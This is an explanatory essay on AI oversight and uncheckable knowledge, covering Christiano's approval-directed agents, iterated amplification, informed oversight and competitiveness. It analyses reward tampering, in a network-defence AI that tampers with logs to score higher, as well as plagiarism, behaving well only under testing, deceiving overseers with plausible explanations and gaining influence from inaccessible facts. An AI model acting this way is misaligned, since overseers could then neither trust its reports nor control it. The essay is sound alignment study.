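# The competitive advantage of AI systems that act on uncheckable knowledge

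## What it means for an overseer to be unable to check what an AI knows

In AI safety, uncheckable knowledge is information that an AI system has and can act on but that the people responsible for the system cannot verify with the resources they have. AI alignment is the field that tries to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Its researchers worry about uncheckable knowledge partly because a system free to act on it may do better work than one limited to what people can verify. If so, competing firms and states have a reason to choose the freer system. Much of this argument comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI when he made an early version of it.

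Paul Christiano gave an example in a podcast interview released in October 2018 by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, but they would be trusting a machine for reasons that no human has examined. Or they can reject it because they don't understand it, in which case, Christiano said, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". They would lose whatever the design was worth and, if they consistently refused such proposals, the value of every later one as well.

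In this debate, an AI system "knows" something if training has left information in the system that shapes its outputs. This definition leaves open whether the system can state that information and whether it has experiences.

### Overseers, reward and approval

The overseer is the person, team or combination of humans and AI systems that evaluates an AI system's actions and sets its reward or approval. After the system acts, the overseer gives the action a score, called the reward, and an algorithm called gradient descent changes the system's internal parameters very slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. As Christiano explained to 80,000 Hours, each change produces a system only slightly better than the one before, and training repeats this process many times. Training instils the habits that scored well, and it instils any that the overseer scored highly by mistake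 as thoroughly as the rest.

So a great deal depends on what the overseer scores. One option is to score only results. For example, a company's owner might reward an AI whenever profits are high, regardless of how it makes the company's decisions. The AI is then an outcome-optimizing system, meaning that its developers train it on measured results, whatever reasoning produced them.

The other option is to score the proposal. The overseer looks at an action and gives a high reward only if it seems likely to turn out well. Christiano calls an AI of this type an approval-directed agent. In his example, an agent named Arthur estimates how a human named Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

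In chess, a program that optimizes for outcomes learns to play moves that win. Arthur, an approval-directed agent, plays moves that his overseer Hugh thinks are good. If Hugh is a middling player, Arthur's moves are middling too, however far ahead the program could have searched. The quality of an approval-directed decision can't exceed the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's. Christiano accepted this limit because he saw safety benefits in approval-direction. If Hugh gets bored and rates actions carelessly, he gets a careless assistant, whereas a small error in the goal of a powerful goal-seeking system can set that system against its user. Christiano also expected approval-direction to capture most of the practical benefit of goal-seeking in most situations.

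An oversight-restricted system takes only actions whose merits its overseer can see beforehand. An approval-directed agent is one example. Another is a system trained with process-based supervision, which rewards each step of the work if an overseer judges that step sound.

### Raising the overseer's ability

If Hugh's ability sets the limit, the natural remedy is to raise it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes doing this through iterated amplification. The method starts with a human expert H and a model X that answers questions at random. H breaks a question into subquestions, passes those to copies of X, and uses their answers to compose an answer to the original question. The combination of H and the copies is written Amplify^H(X), and X learns by predicting its answers. At first the copies return nonsense, so H answers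 the easy questions unaided and X learns to answer them. H can then use the copies' help to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer as well. At each point the combination is modestly smarter than X alone, and it improves as X does. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H, which might be able to take on tasks that no single person can judge, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network.

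A human with this kind of help is called an amplified overseer. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that the hope is for the overseer to always stay smarter than the AI being trained.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* formally states the difficulty of overseeing an AI. A strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an action y, and B gives it a reward B(y). B cares about U(y), the action's real worth. From A's position, maximizing the reward is equivalent to maximizing real worth if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A has no information it could use to predict B's errors. This condition can fail even when B is smarter than A.

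Christiano gives the example of an agent trained to produce original art. Its parameters may encode features of an existing painting. An overseer who doesn't know that painting will mistake a copy for good original work and give it full reward, so training reinforces the copying. This can happen even if the overseer is far more intelligent than the agent.

According to Christiano, the overseer needs to know everything the agent knows, but nothing more. For example, an AI might have to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer doesn't need to carry out the long investigation that would reveal which one. It only needs to judge which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the AI's evidence. If the overseer has all of that evidence, an approval-directed agent earns its best rating by choosing the more likely box. But if the agent has a clue that the overseer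 has missed, its best route to a high rating is to choose the box the overseer favours, so it has no reason to use the clue. A rival system whose developers reward it for retrieving the diamond would use it.

Clues of this sort are hard to rule out. A model trained by gradient descent on a large body of data learns regularities that nobody wrote down, and an amplified overseer, working by explicit questions and subquestions, may not recover them all.

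### Accessible and inaccessible information

Christiano calls information accessible if an overseer can get it from a model through direct checking or transfer, and inaccessible otherwise.

The simpler way to check a claim is to test it directly. An overseer who wants to know whether a model predicts Alice's remarks correctly can wait for Alice to speak. In practice, checking is a matter of degree, but under the definition a claim is checkable if the overseer can test it even once during training. Randomized experiments also count, since they test claims about what Alice would do under conditions that an experimenter can create.

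Through transfer, an answer can be accessible even though nobody has checked it. This happens when the simplest model that answers the checkable questions correctly also answers the further question correctly. For example, a model that learns to forecast the next minute, hour and day might also forecast the next year. It would do so if the simplest way to forecast tomorrow correctly were an accurate physical simulation, because the simulation could be run for longer. Christiano finds this kind of transfer dicey and doesn't claim to know whether long-range forecasts are accessible.

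The accessible facts are the smallest set closed under the two mechanisms, so a fact that the overseer reaches by one of them can help in checking the next. Everything outside the set is inaccessible. Three of his paired examples, with the accessible question on the left:

| Accessible | Inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
| What do I see on my computer screen? | Is my computer compromised? |
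| Is this argument convincing? | Is this argument correct? |

A model may well need knowledge that an overseer can't check to do well on tasks that the overseer can check. For example, one good way to predict what Alice will say is to model her thoughts. But a model that does this can't necessarily put those thoughts into words. That takes additional machinery, which Christiano calls a "last mile", and training on Alice's remarks alone doesn't reward the model for developing it.

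Rewarding the model for explaining itself isn't enough either. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, which restates Christiano's idea for newcomers, gives the example of a model that predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream. The true explanation is that Bob refuses it every third day and today is one of those days. A false explanation, that Bob refuses ice cream on cold days and today is cold, sounds more natural. An overseer who can't tell which is true may well reward the false one more, and the model then learns to produce whatever explanation is most convincing.

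Inaccessible information and uncheckable knowledge overlap but aren't quite the same. The accelerator's performance is accessible because someone can build it and measure it. An overseer still can't check the physics behind the design if they can't follow the argument and can't get the help they'd need to understand it.

### Reasons and results

With the accelerator, an overseer can check the result but not the reasons behind it. This is common in ordinary life. A baker presses a piece of dough and decides that it needs another ten minutes, but she can't say much about why, except that it felt slack. Her employer can still tell from the bread whether she was right, and after a few hundred loaves has a record of how often she is.

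In other cases an overseer can check the reasons but not the result. Suppose a lawyer drafts a will that puts money in trust for the client's grandchildren. The client can check the reasoning behind each clause, and pay a second lawyer to check it too, but will die before anyone finds out whether the trust worked as intended.

Sometimes an overseer can check neither the evidence for a claim nor whether the claim is true. Suppose a man's friend, who is good at reading people, tells him that a colleague is polite to him but dislikes him. The friend can't point to anything in particular, and the colleague would deny it whether or not it were true. Christiano uses a similar hunch to illustrate his worry, which is less about scientific hypotheses, since those are usually simple enough to state, than about large bodies of intuition where the only evidence for them is that they have predicted well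 in the past.

These cases have different implications for whether to reward results or approved proposals. With the dough, a system trained on outcomes can learn to act on reasons that nobody understands, while an approval-directed agent has to wait for an overseer who understands them. With the will, no result arrives soon enough to reward, so the overseer can only judge the reasoning. Neither method gets a direct signal about the colleague's dislike. But a system that learns to pursue a different, measurable goal may pick up the hidden fact and exploit it, and an overseer who attends only to what it can measure will miss that fact, much like a company run entirely on A/B tests (trials that compare two versions of something on a chosen metric).

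### Competitiveness and the alignment tax

An overseer with no rivals could turn down every accelerator it didn't understand. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure is "in some sense" the only reason there is a problem, since people whose property was secure could take things slowly and insist on understanding them. He then qualified this, saying that most people want nicer things next year, so many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even with nobody to race against. He guessed that without competition the problem would be perhaps a third as large.

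Competitiveness is how close a safe system comes to the best unsafe alternative. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, divides it up as follows:

- A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals.
- It is cost-competitive to the extent that it is no more expensive to build or operate.
- It is date-competitive to the extent that developers can have it as early as its rivals, or not much later.

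Whether an AI system's performance, cost or completion date matters most depends on the kind of competition. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a single AI system improves so fast that its owners gain control of the future. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price loses because it takes 100 days longer to build. In another, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, so a 100-day delay hardly matters, and performance and cost determine which designs spread. Kokotajlo thought iterated amplification was decent on date but weaker on cost and performance, though he called this only a "hot take".

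Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides competitiveness differently, into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished product would fill the economic roles that people want advanced AI to fill. He says that amplification, which trains a model to imitate a tree of humans consulting one another, won't perform well enough if the hardest tasks depend on intuitive flashes of insight that the tree can't replicate. He also rejects building nothing, which he argues is safe in itself but doesn't change what would have happened anyway.

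The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that developers give up to make a system safe. In the accelerator case, the overseer may give up any of these. Rejecting the design means giving up performance. Hiring physicists to work through the argument, or running many copies of the AI to break it down, costs money. Delaying construction until somebody understands the design takes time, during which a competitor may build it.

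Christiano and colleagues measured a tax of this kind on a small scale. They took five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and compared amplification with training directly on the correct answers. Amplification solved the problems with, at worst, a modest slowdown. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, but the researchers kept the elapsed time the same by generating the training data on a parallel machine, so most of the tax was extra computation. Amplification also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question down, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human expert and could break down every question in the set, so the experiment did not test arguments that the overseer had no way to take apart.

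## Good actions whose reasons the overseer cannot follow

An overseer could guard against uncheckable knowledge by giving a low rating to every action it doesn't understand. In an online discussion of one of Christiano's essays on designing rewards, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked him why this wouldn't be enough. Dai accepted that the rule would limit an agent to its overseer's level, but he thought this was tolerable because amplification could raise that level later.

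Christiano answered with an abstract case in which an action, X, turns out well in practice but discovering why is quite hard. Building the particle accelerator that nobody understands would be an example. An agent whose overseer rejects whatever it can't follow never takes X. Amplification may eventually produce an overseer who can follow the reasons for X, but perhaps not until the agent is much more capable. By then there will be a more sophisticated action, Y, which also turns out well, for reasons that only a still more capable overseer could follow.

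Christiano also found it unclear what "only accept actions that we understand" would mean. Any action has many consequences that an overseer understands and many that it doesn't. Someone who emails a supplier to ask for an earlier delivery knows roughly what the supplier will do, but not which other customers' orders will be delayed. An overseer that rejected every action with an unforeseen consequence would reject everything. It therefore has to decide how much understanding to require, and the more it requires, the more good actions it rejects.

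### Four premises

Christiano made the argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Some actions reliably turn out well for reasons that the overseer can't work out at a cost it can afford.
2. These actions are worth substantially more than the best alternatives that the overseer does understand.
3. Training leads AI systems to such actions before overseers can explain them.
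4. As overseers improve, AI systems improve too, so at every stage there are new actions of this kind.

If all four are true, an oversight-restricted system stays behind an outcome-optimizing one for as long as both keep developing. If only the first three are true, the restricted system eventually catches up.

Such actions clearly exist. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could say how it worked, and Christiano found it plausible that such regularities are very important to intelligent human behaviour. But a system can be hard to design by hand without containing any uncheckable knowledge. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Running it is much easier than choosing the line's slope by hand, yet he thinks the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. The overseer has to know the facts a model has learned, but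 doesn't have to understand everything the model does.

An overseer who rejects X loses the difference in value between X and the best action it can explain. That loss could be two minutes if X is a faster delivery route, or many lives if X is the only effective treatment for a disease. Dai asked Christiano for an example of how a restricted system would fail to be competitive, but the case of X and Y doesn't provide one because it includes no numbers. Christiano's claim that these actions are valuable was a judgement about plausibility.

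Dai guessed that the agent has an advantage over the overseer because it retains something from all its past training, while the overseer starts afresh with each action it rates. He suggested giving the overseer access to the same training data. Christiano replied that the overseer might still not be able to use the data as effectively as the agent does. He thought access to the data was a reason to believe the problem might be solvable, but did not prove that it was solved.

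This premise is most plausible where testing something is easier than explaining it, as with a chemical that researchers can feed to mice. It is much less plausible where theory comes first, as when an engineer calculates what load a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it. An overseer who insists on seeing that calculation gives up very little.

The persistent lag is the most doubtful of the four. Suppose an agent at level n can recognise good actions up to difficulty n + 1, while an overseer built from copies of that agent can explain actions up to difficulty n. If action X has difficulty 5, the agent can recognise it at level 4 and the overseer can explain it at level 5. But at level 5 the agent can also recognise action Y, which has difficulty 6. The overseer eventually explains every action, but at each level the agent can recognise good actions that the overseer cannot yet explain.

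If the overseer's reach is instead 1.5n − 1, then at level 2 it can explain actions up to difficulty 2, while the agent can recognise actions up to difficulty 3. At level 4 both limits are 5, and at higher levels the overseer's is greater. So whether the lag persists depends on how quickly the overseer's reach grows compared with the agent's. Christiano did not estimate either rate and said only that amplification "might not" fix the problem in time. The lag also disappears in tasks that have a best possible action, such as noughts and crosses, once the overseer understands that action.

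Christiano was explaining why his own scheme needs a solution to what he calls informed oversight, the problem of working out everything an agent knows about how good a proposed action is. He concluded that approval-directed agents aren't competitive unless somebody solves something like this problem. We need experiments as well as argument to find out whether better-equipped overseers can do so.

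### Relying on the track record

Dai thought Christiano was asking too much of the overseer. By "understand" he had meant only that the overseer can see for itself that an action is good, even if it can't put the reason into words. If X has worked many times, the overseer can look at those occasions and approve X the next time. The agent's whole explanation could be that X works and that the overseer can check.

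If this is right, the first form of the argument fails, because X is available to the restricted system. Christiano responded that an overseer who accepts "well it worked, didn't it?" again knows less than its agent. For example, the agent may know why an action that looked good wasn't actually good.

Yet he didn't want overseers to ignore track records. He granted that an overseer will sometimes expect an action to turn out well because similar actions have, and that this kind of reasoning seems too important to leave out. An overseer who refuses to reason this way sacrifices competitiveness, but reasoning this way brings the danger back, even if the overseer rates every action before seeing its result.

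Christiano attributed their confusion to mixing up several proposals, and Dai accepted this. Sometimes Christiano was explaining why a cautious overseer would have an uncompetitive agent, and sometimes why the obvious way to make the agent competitive would be unsafe. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the other. Someone who thinks relying on track records is safe enough will conclude that the competitive disadvantage is small. Someone who thinks it is unsafe, but that obscure actions are rarely worth much, will reach the same conclusion but tell the overseer to refuse them.

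### Asking the agent for an explanation

Dai also suggested that the agent could output an explanation with each action, which the overseer could use as a hint when judging the action. An overseer who would never have thought of an action might recognise that it is good once told why.

Christiano saw two difficulties. The first is that an overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and an agent that seeks approval has no reason to give one. A second AI could be rewarded for finding faults. This leads to debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, but someone then has to show that debate works. The second difficulty is that an agent may know something because of complicated regularities in its training data, and a hint isn't enough to convey those to the overseer.

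In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers a proposal that Christiano had raised for encouraging candour by rewarding informative explanations. The agent is trained to choose an action and an explanation together, to maximize the overseer's evaluation of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders says the problem arises when a good explanation lowers the overseer's evaluation of the action.

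Take the agent that passes off copied paintings as original art. Suppose the overseer gives a painting 8 points if it seems original and 2 if it turns out to be a copy, and adds 3 points for an informative explanation. The agent gets 5 points if it copies a painting and admits it, but 8 if it keeps quiet. If the explanation were worth 7 points, admitting the copy would earn 9, and the agent would score higher by being honest. But a bonus that large would also favour work that is easy to explain over better work that isn't, which is the handicap Dai hoped explanations would remove.

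Another participant in the discussion described a worse agent, which searches all possible plans for one that serves a harmful goal but looks good to the overseer under an ordinary explanation. It then outputs the plan with that explanation. Giving confusing actions a low rating doesn't stop this agent, because nothing it proposes is confusing.

Dai didn't think such an agent would survive training. A similar agent that cared slightly more about looking good, and slightly less about the harmful goal, would earn higher ratings. Training should therefore move towards that second agent, and if it went on long enough, the harmful goal should vanish. The other participant agreed in theory but pointed out that in practice training isn't guaranteed to find the best-scoring agent. Dai saw a different danger in this process. An agent trained very hard to look good may come across flaws in the overseer's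 judgement, or bugs in its code, and exploit them without having any harmful goal.

The same participant compared the harmful agent to a lobbyist or a spy, who can also make a plan look better than it is. Dai replied that a lobbyist knows details that the politician doesn't and has more time for the issue. In iterated amplification, the overseer sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. The participant accepted that the analogy was imperfect and said this was why the outcome was uncertain.

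Christiano thought it wasn't obvious that rewarding an agent for convincing its overseer, with or without an explanation, encourages the right behaviour, and he knew of no particular argument that it would.

### Defending a network

Dai asked for an example with higher stakes than plagiarised art, and Christiano described an AI that protects a computer network. Its owner wants to be safe from attack, so he gives the AI a high reward whenever it looks as if nobody has attacked him. The AI searches for an action that it expects will lead him to conclude he wasn't attacked. It could achieve this by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever he uses to detect them.

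Let p be the chance of a successful attack and d the chance that the owner detects it. If he gives a reward of 1 when he sees no attack and 0 when he sees one, and there are no false alarms, then

expected reward = 1 − pd.

The owner cares about p, but the reward depends only on p multiplied by d. An AI that halves the owner's chance of detecting an attack therefore gets exactly as much extra reward as one that halves the chance of an attack. Some made-up figures:

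| Action | Chance of an attack (p) | Chance of detecting it (d) | Expected reward | Chance of no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20% | 90% | 0.82 | 80% |
| Repair weak points | 10% | 90% | 0.91 | 90% |
| Tamper with the logs | 20% | 10% | 0.98 | 80% |

Tampering earns the most reward and leaves the owner no safer than if the AI had done nothing. Training on this reward will favour tampering if the AI can do it unnoticed. Christiano said the same can happen to someone who wants an AI to acquire resources for him, since the AI can convince him that he has resources when he doesn't.

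Everitt and Hutter (2019) address the general form of this problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They ask whether sufficiently intelligent agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, inevitably find ways to shortcut their reward signal. They think the answer affects how far developers can scale up reinforcement learning and whether safe general AI will require some other method.

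Watching the AI more closely doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Christiano pointed out that an overseer who sees every bit that crosses a network interface has learned almost nothing, since a harmless-looking sequence of bits can cause a lot of trouble. The overseer has to know what the bits will do at least as well as the AI does.

Dai objected that people make this mistake without any AI. For example, a network administrator with an imperfect attack detector might try several defences, one of which happens to confuse the detector into missing real attacks. She sees a run of good results and keeps using that defence. Relying on its track record has misled her, even though nobody tried to deceive her.

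The objection is sound, and it shows that the danger doesn't require an AI that wants to deceive anyone. The administrator tries perhaps a dozen defences, and it would be bad luck if one of them fooled her detector, but training can search through millions and keep whatever scores well. Christiano had made the related point earlier in the exchange that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves usually understand why those decisions work, unless they get lucky or run a really powerful search, and that powerful searches are dangerous for the same reason.

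### Copying the overseer instead

If the search for high-scoring actions causes the problem, developers could instead train the agent to imitate what the amplified overseer would do, which would not reward it for fooling a detector. Dai asked whether the problem would remain under this kind of supervised learning.

Christiano agreed that this would remove part of the problem, since no reward would encourage the wrong thing. Developers would still need informed oversight to find out whether the agent had picked up some other aim during training. He also didn't see how an agent trained only by imitation could be competitive, unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing.

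Dai wasn't persuaded. As far as he knew, people choose reinforcement learning when nobody can demonstrate the task, when ratings are cheaper than demonstrations, or when they want the agent to outperform the demonstrator. None of these seemed to apply to a developer whose amplified overseer already performs at the level they want. Another participant answered that, with limited computing power, it may be much easier for an agent to find an action the overseer approves of than to imitate the overseer directly.

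Ratings also cost money. Christiano estimated that if the overseer is ten times as expensive to run as the agent, it should rate fewer than one in ten of the agent's actions. If the agent takes 1,000 actions at $1 each, rating 100 of them at $10 each doubles the total cost, while rating 10 adds 10%. The agent must then learn from few ratings, and Dai asked whether that could compete with ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown could be very small compared with the loss from giving up reinforcement learning.

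Dai raised another disadvantage of training an agent to please an overseer. An agent trained on a simple reward, such as profit, can build an accurate internal model of that reward and use it to test many candidate actions. An agent trained to please an overseer whose evaluations take many resources has to model something far more complicated. Each test takes more computation, so the agent can test fewer actions and may choose worse ones. If Dai is right, this agent falls behind even when its overseer could have explained every action it considered.

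### Medicines that nobody could explain

People in medicine have long relied on track records. According to its leaflet, the drug Provigil keeps people awake by an unknown mechanism. Drug companies have often worked by trial and error, giving new substances to mice and testing the promising ones in humans. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) calls this a debt because people benefit from an answer first and still owe the explanation. Aspirin dates from the late nineteenth century, but scientists explained how it works only in the late twentieth. A regulator who approved only drugs with a known mechanism would have kept it from several generations of patients.

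The regulator, which is a kind of overseer, therefore accepts actions that it can't explain, and patients are much better off for it. This supports Dai and also suggests that a checkable design can include some actions whose reasons are unknown, provided someone has tested them properly.

A randomized trial assigns patients by chance to a drug or a comparison treatment. If the groups are large and one does clearly better, the drug is the likely cause, however it works. But the trial measures particular outcomes, in particular patients, over a limited period. It can miss rare side effects, effects that take ten years to appear, and interactions with other drugs. Ten drugs can be combined in 1,013 ways, including 45 pairs, and nobody tests them all. Companies and doctors usually discover bad interactions after the drugs are on sale.

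Larger or longer trials reduce these gaps in coverage. Christiano was worried about a different gap. Trial organisers often hide from patients and doctors who is getting the real drug, because people behave differently when they know. But the drug itself, such as modafinil (the active ingredient of Provigil), has the same effect on a volunteer in a trial as on a customer who buys it later.

An AI system that can tell when someone is testing it could pass by behaving well only during tests. Restaurant staff who recognise the health inspector can do the same by cleaning the kitchen only when she arrives. After a hundred good reports, she would still know little about the kitchen on other days. Visiting on random dates wouldn't help, because the staff would still recognise her.

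A test can also go wrong when the thing being tested doesn't respond to the test. Suppose a company screens thousands of substances for pain relief and keeps the ones with the fewest patient complaints. Some of these may relieve pain, but others may make patients too drowsy to complain. The more substances the company screens, the more likely it is to find one that reduces complaints without reducing pain. The company can check the results against nurses' notes, which a drug can't alter. But an AI that defends a network may be able to alter both the main record and the backup.

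Outsiders can also exploit a system with a good record. Zittrain describes how students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked unchanged, yet Google's image-recognition system identified it as guacamole with complete confidence. The system's earlier successes were on photographs that nobody had designed to fool it.

In a later discussion, Christiano tried to say when a track record is enough. His example was Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who arrived at many theorems by intuition. Christiano thought it legitimate to trust Ramanujan's intuitions after comparing them with proofs, as long as they yield only claims of the kind that proofs have confirmed. He thought more is required when the same intuitions also support claims that nobody can verify.

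Two hypotheses fit the record equally well. The process may produce true statements in general, or only where someone can check. Both hypotheses predict a perfect score on every checkable claim, so correct answers cannot favour one over the other. If the odds were 9 to 1 for the first hypothesis at the start, they are still 9 to 1 after a thousand correct answers. An overseer who found the first hypothesis much more likely to begin with can reasonably trust the process. But an overseer who relies on ten independent processes, each with 9 to 1 odds of being reliable, has only about a 35% chance that all ten are.

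When a questioner worried that the probability of the second hypothesis might be close to 50%, Christiano asked where that number came from. He added that a process that is right only when someone checks it is probably not catastrophic in itself. It becomes catastrophic when the process has a goal of its own and gives true answers to earn trust that it will later exploit. The overseer then has to find out what is going on inside the process that its answers don't reveal. A regulator can approve modafinil on its record because the drug has no such inner workings. An owner can't judge a network-defence system that way if it has learned which attacks the owner can't see, because its record would look the same whether it stopped those attacks or let them through.

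## Important facts that no one can measure

Once somebody has built the particle accelerator, everyone can see whether it works. The owner of a computer network may never find out whether his AI has kept attackers out. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, develops a second form of the argument around cases like the network, where people can't check the state of the world even after the AI has acted. He gives three conditions under which inaccessible information becomes a safety problem:

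1. People care about inaccessible facts, so they can't judge plans by checkable consequences alone.
2. Agents that are blind to these facts lose out to agents that take them into account.
3. Some AI systems can use these facts to gain influence, for instance because they pursue a long-term goal that is itself accessible.

People merely miss an opportunity if no AI system can exploit the hidden facts that they care about and would benefit from using. The danger comes from AI systems that exploit such facts for purposes that conflict with human ones. If the facts matter enough, these systems could outcompete people and divert most of civilization's resources.

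People care about facts they can't check. Parents want their daughter to be happy at boarding school, and her cheerful letters home are only a sign that she is. Someone who cared only about living longer could ask an AI which actions would prolong his life and then take them, provided that life expectancy was accessible. Christiano thinks most of what we want isn't like this. We care about what goes on in other people's heads, about things far away in space and time, and about reaching correct moral conclusions, not just believing we have reached them. He doubts that anyone can find one checkable quantity that captures all of this and then maximize it.

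### A company run entirely on A/B tests

People could avoid the problem of judging the long run by asking AI only for help with the next year or so, such as acquiring resources and staying safe. They would still need to know how well things were going. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B tests on metrics that are easy to check. He expects it to burn every resource it can't measure:

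- its code becomes unmaintainable and its other infrastructure crumbles;
- it uses up its customers' goodwill;
- it makes no progress in research;
- it can no longer hire people;
- it gets into trouble with regulators.

Suppose this company sells subscriptions and tests a web page that hides the cancel button. The page brings in an extra £10,000 over a fortnight, but costs £30,000 over the following year because annoyed customers leave and warn their friends. The company sees only the first figure, so it keeps the page. After 50 decisions like this, it has recorded £500,000 in gains but is £1 million worse off.

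Competitors can make this worse. A supplier who knows that the company counts only the purchase price can offer a discount in return for terms that will hurt the company later. Christiano argues more generally that other actors can lure someone into bad trades by hiding the real downsides.

Society works hard to make business checkable through accounts, audits and contracts, but managers still have to judge what a patent is worth or which relationships will matter in five years. Christiano expects hidden facts to matter more in cybersecurity, biology and finance. He isn't sure even a bank balance is accessible. The owner can read her statement, but she can't necessarily check who controls the account or what would happen if she tried to spend the money.

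Christiano offered the company as an intuition pump, and it doesn't measure anything. Real companies combine tests with managers' judgement, and a manager can protect goodwill without being able to verify it. The example shows that a company loses money by ignoring unmeasured things, but it doesn't show that an overseer with AI help would have to ignore them. A longer test can also reveal some hidden facts. If the company had tested its page for a year, it would have seen the £30,000 loss. Christiano's argument holds only if there are important facts that neither human judgement nor a longer test would catch in time.

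One reader suggested measuring a person's resources in general, instead of listing them, by averaging how well she could achieve each of many possible goals from her present position. Goodwill and sound code would raise this average, since they help with almost any goal. But the reader pointed out that nobody can observe the average directly, because it depends on what would happen if the person pursued goals that she won't pursue. Christiano agreed that access to this quantity would be progress, though he thought it would leave out things that matter, such as people's ability to deliberate safely.

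### Copying a rival's strategy

People who can't work out a good strategy themselves might copy one. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%, and considers whether the humans could expect to keep 99% of the long-term future.

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, argued from symmetry that humans could keep their share of influence. If humans have 99% of the resources and an unaligned AI has 1%, the humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, each of the 100 parties should end up with an equal share, so the humans together get 99%. This requires that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy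 that gains it a similar amount of flexible influence. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In certain symmetric games, the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could use the same winning strategy. The idea also works quite well for money. If an unaligned AI makes a fortune by investing in shipping, an aligned AI can make the same investments and put the proceeds in its owners' account.

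Christiano's *Inaccessible Information* compares two plans. Plan A is something an AI could do to bring about an arbitrary outcome, such as a universe full of paperclips. Plan A\* would help humans get what they want over the long term without putting them at a competitive disadvantage in the short term. Even if A\* exists, people can't use it unless they can recognise it. They would be in trouble if the fact that A leads to paperclips were accessible but the fact that A\* leads to human flourishing were not.

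Suppose a group of humans plans to buy every company that makes an essential computer part. Their AI advisers draft ten versions of the purchase, each with thousands of pages of contracts. One version leaves the humans in control, and the other nine transfer control to someone else after a few years. If the humans can't tell the versions apart, they have a 10% chance of choosing the one that keeps them in control. An AI that pursues paperclips doesn't have to guess if it can tell which version leads to paperclips.

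Wei Dai had raised a similar difficulty about the 2019 essay. He pointed out that people may be unable to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it. He also saw a tension between an AI respecting its user's short-term preferences, mistakes included, and competing well over the long term. Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something more like a preference for acquiring influence that the user can use later, not an instruction such as "start a car company".

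To Dai, Christiano seemed to use the term for narrow preferences when he argued that such an AI was safe, and for much broader ones when he argued that it was competitive. Christiano answered that he meant the preferences a user would have on reflection, and that the AI would learn from an even smarter AI system how valuable resources are.

When Dai later asked whether these reflective preferences might themselves be inaccessible, Christiano agreed. They depend on how good the user's situation really is, which depends on which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is and whether somebody is manipulating the user. An amplified overseer might fail to recover any of this. Christiano said he hadn't become more pessimistic about amplification and was trying to identify its hardest cases.

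### Why an AI trained on measurements might not make the company's mistake

An outcome-optimizing system also learns from measured results. If its developers reward it for revenue in each two-week period, training should teach it to hide the cancel button. It would then use up the same resources as the A/B-test company, and it is hard to see why competitors would lose to it.

Developers can reduce the problem by measuring for longer. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 analysis from an AI safety organisation, describes how basic reinforcement learning treats delayed results. Training strengthens an action in proportion to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

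Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each time step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast later rewards lose weight. Suppose each step is a day, and hiding the button earns £10,000 immediately but causes a £30,000 loss 365 days later. If γ is 0.99, the loss counts for only about £770, so training favours hiding the button. If γ is 0.999, it counts for about £20,800, so training favours leaving the button where it was. But a high γ helps only if training continues until the loss arrives. Developers might wait a year to find out whether a decision was wise, but they can't wait 50 years.

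Christiano suggests that, through transfer, a system that learns to predict total reward over the next 50 minutes may also be able to predict total reward over the next 50 years. If the system then pursues 50-year reward, every hidden fact that affects that reward becomes useful to it. Goodwill matters because customers who leave stop paying, and sound code matters because somebody will have to change it. The system can act on its own estimates of these things without reporting them to anyone.

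Christiano thinks a system might be able to predict some quantity that happens to be natural in its own internal representation, instead of total reward. More generally, a model will still do something in conditions very unlike its training. He thinks the best reason to expect it not to plan intelligently over long periods is that it lacks the ability and knowledge to do so. Once it has them, he thinks, it will probably use them somehow.

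This is the least certain step in the argument. If the system's goal doesn't extend beyond the period its developers measure, it has no reason to preserve goodwill that brings benefits only afterwards, and a company with sensible managers could beat it. A system could also be able to plan 50 years ahead without tending to do so.

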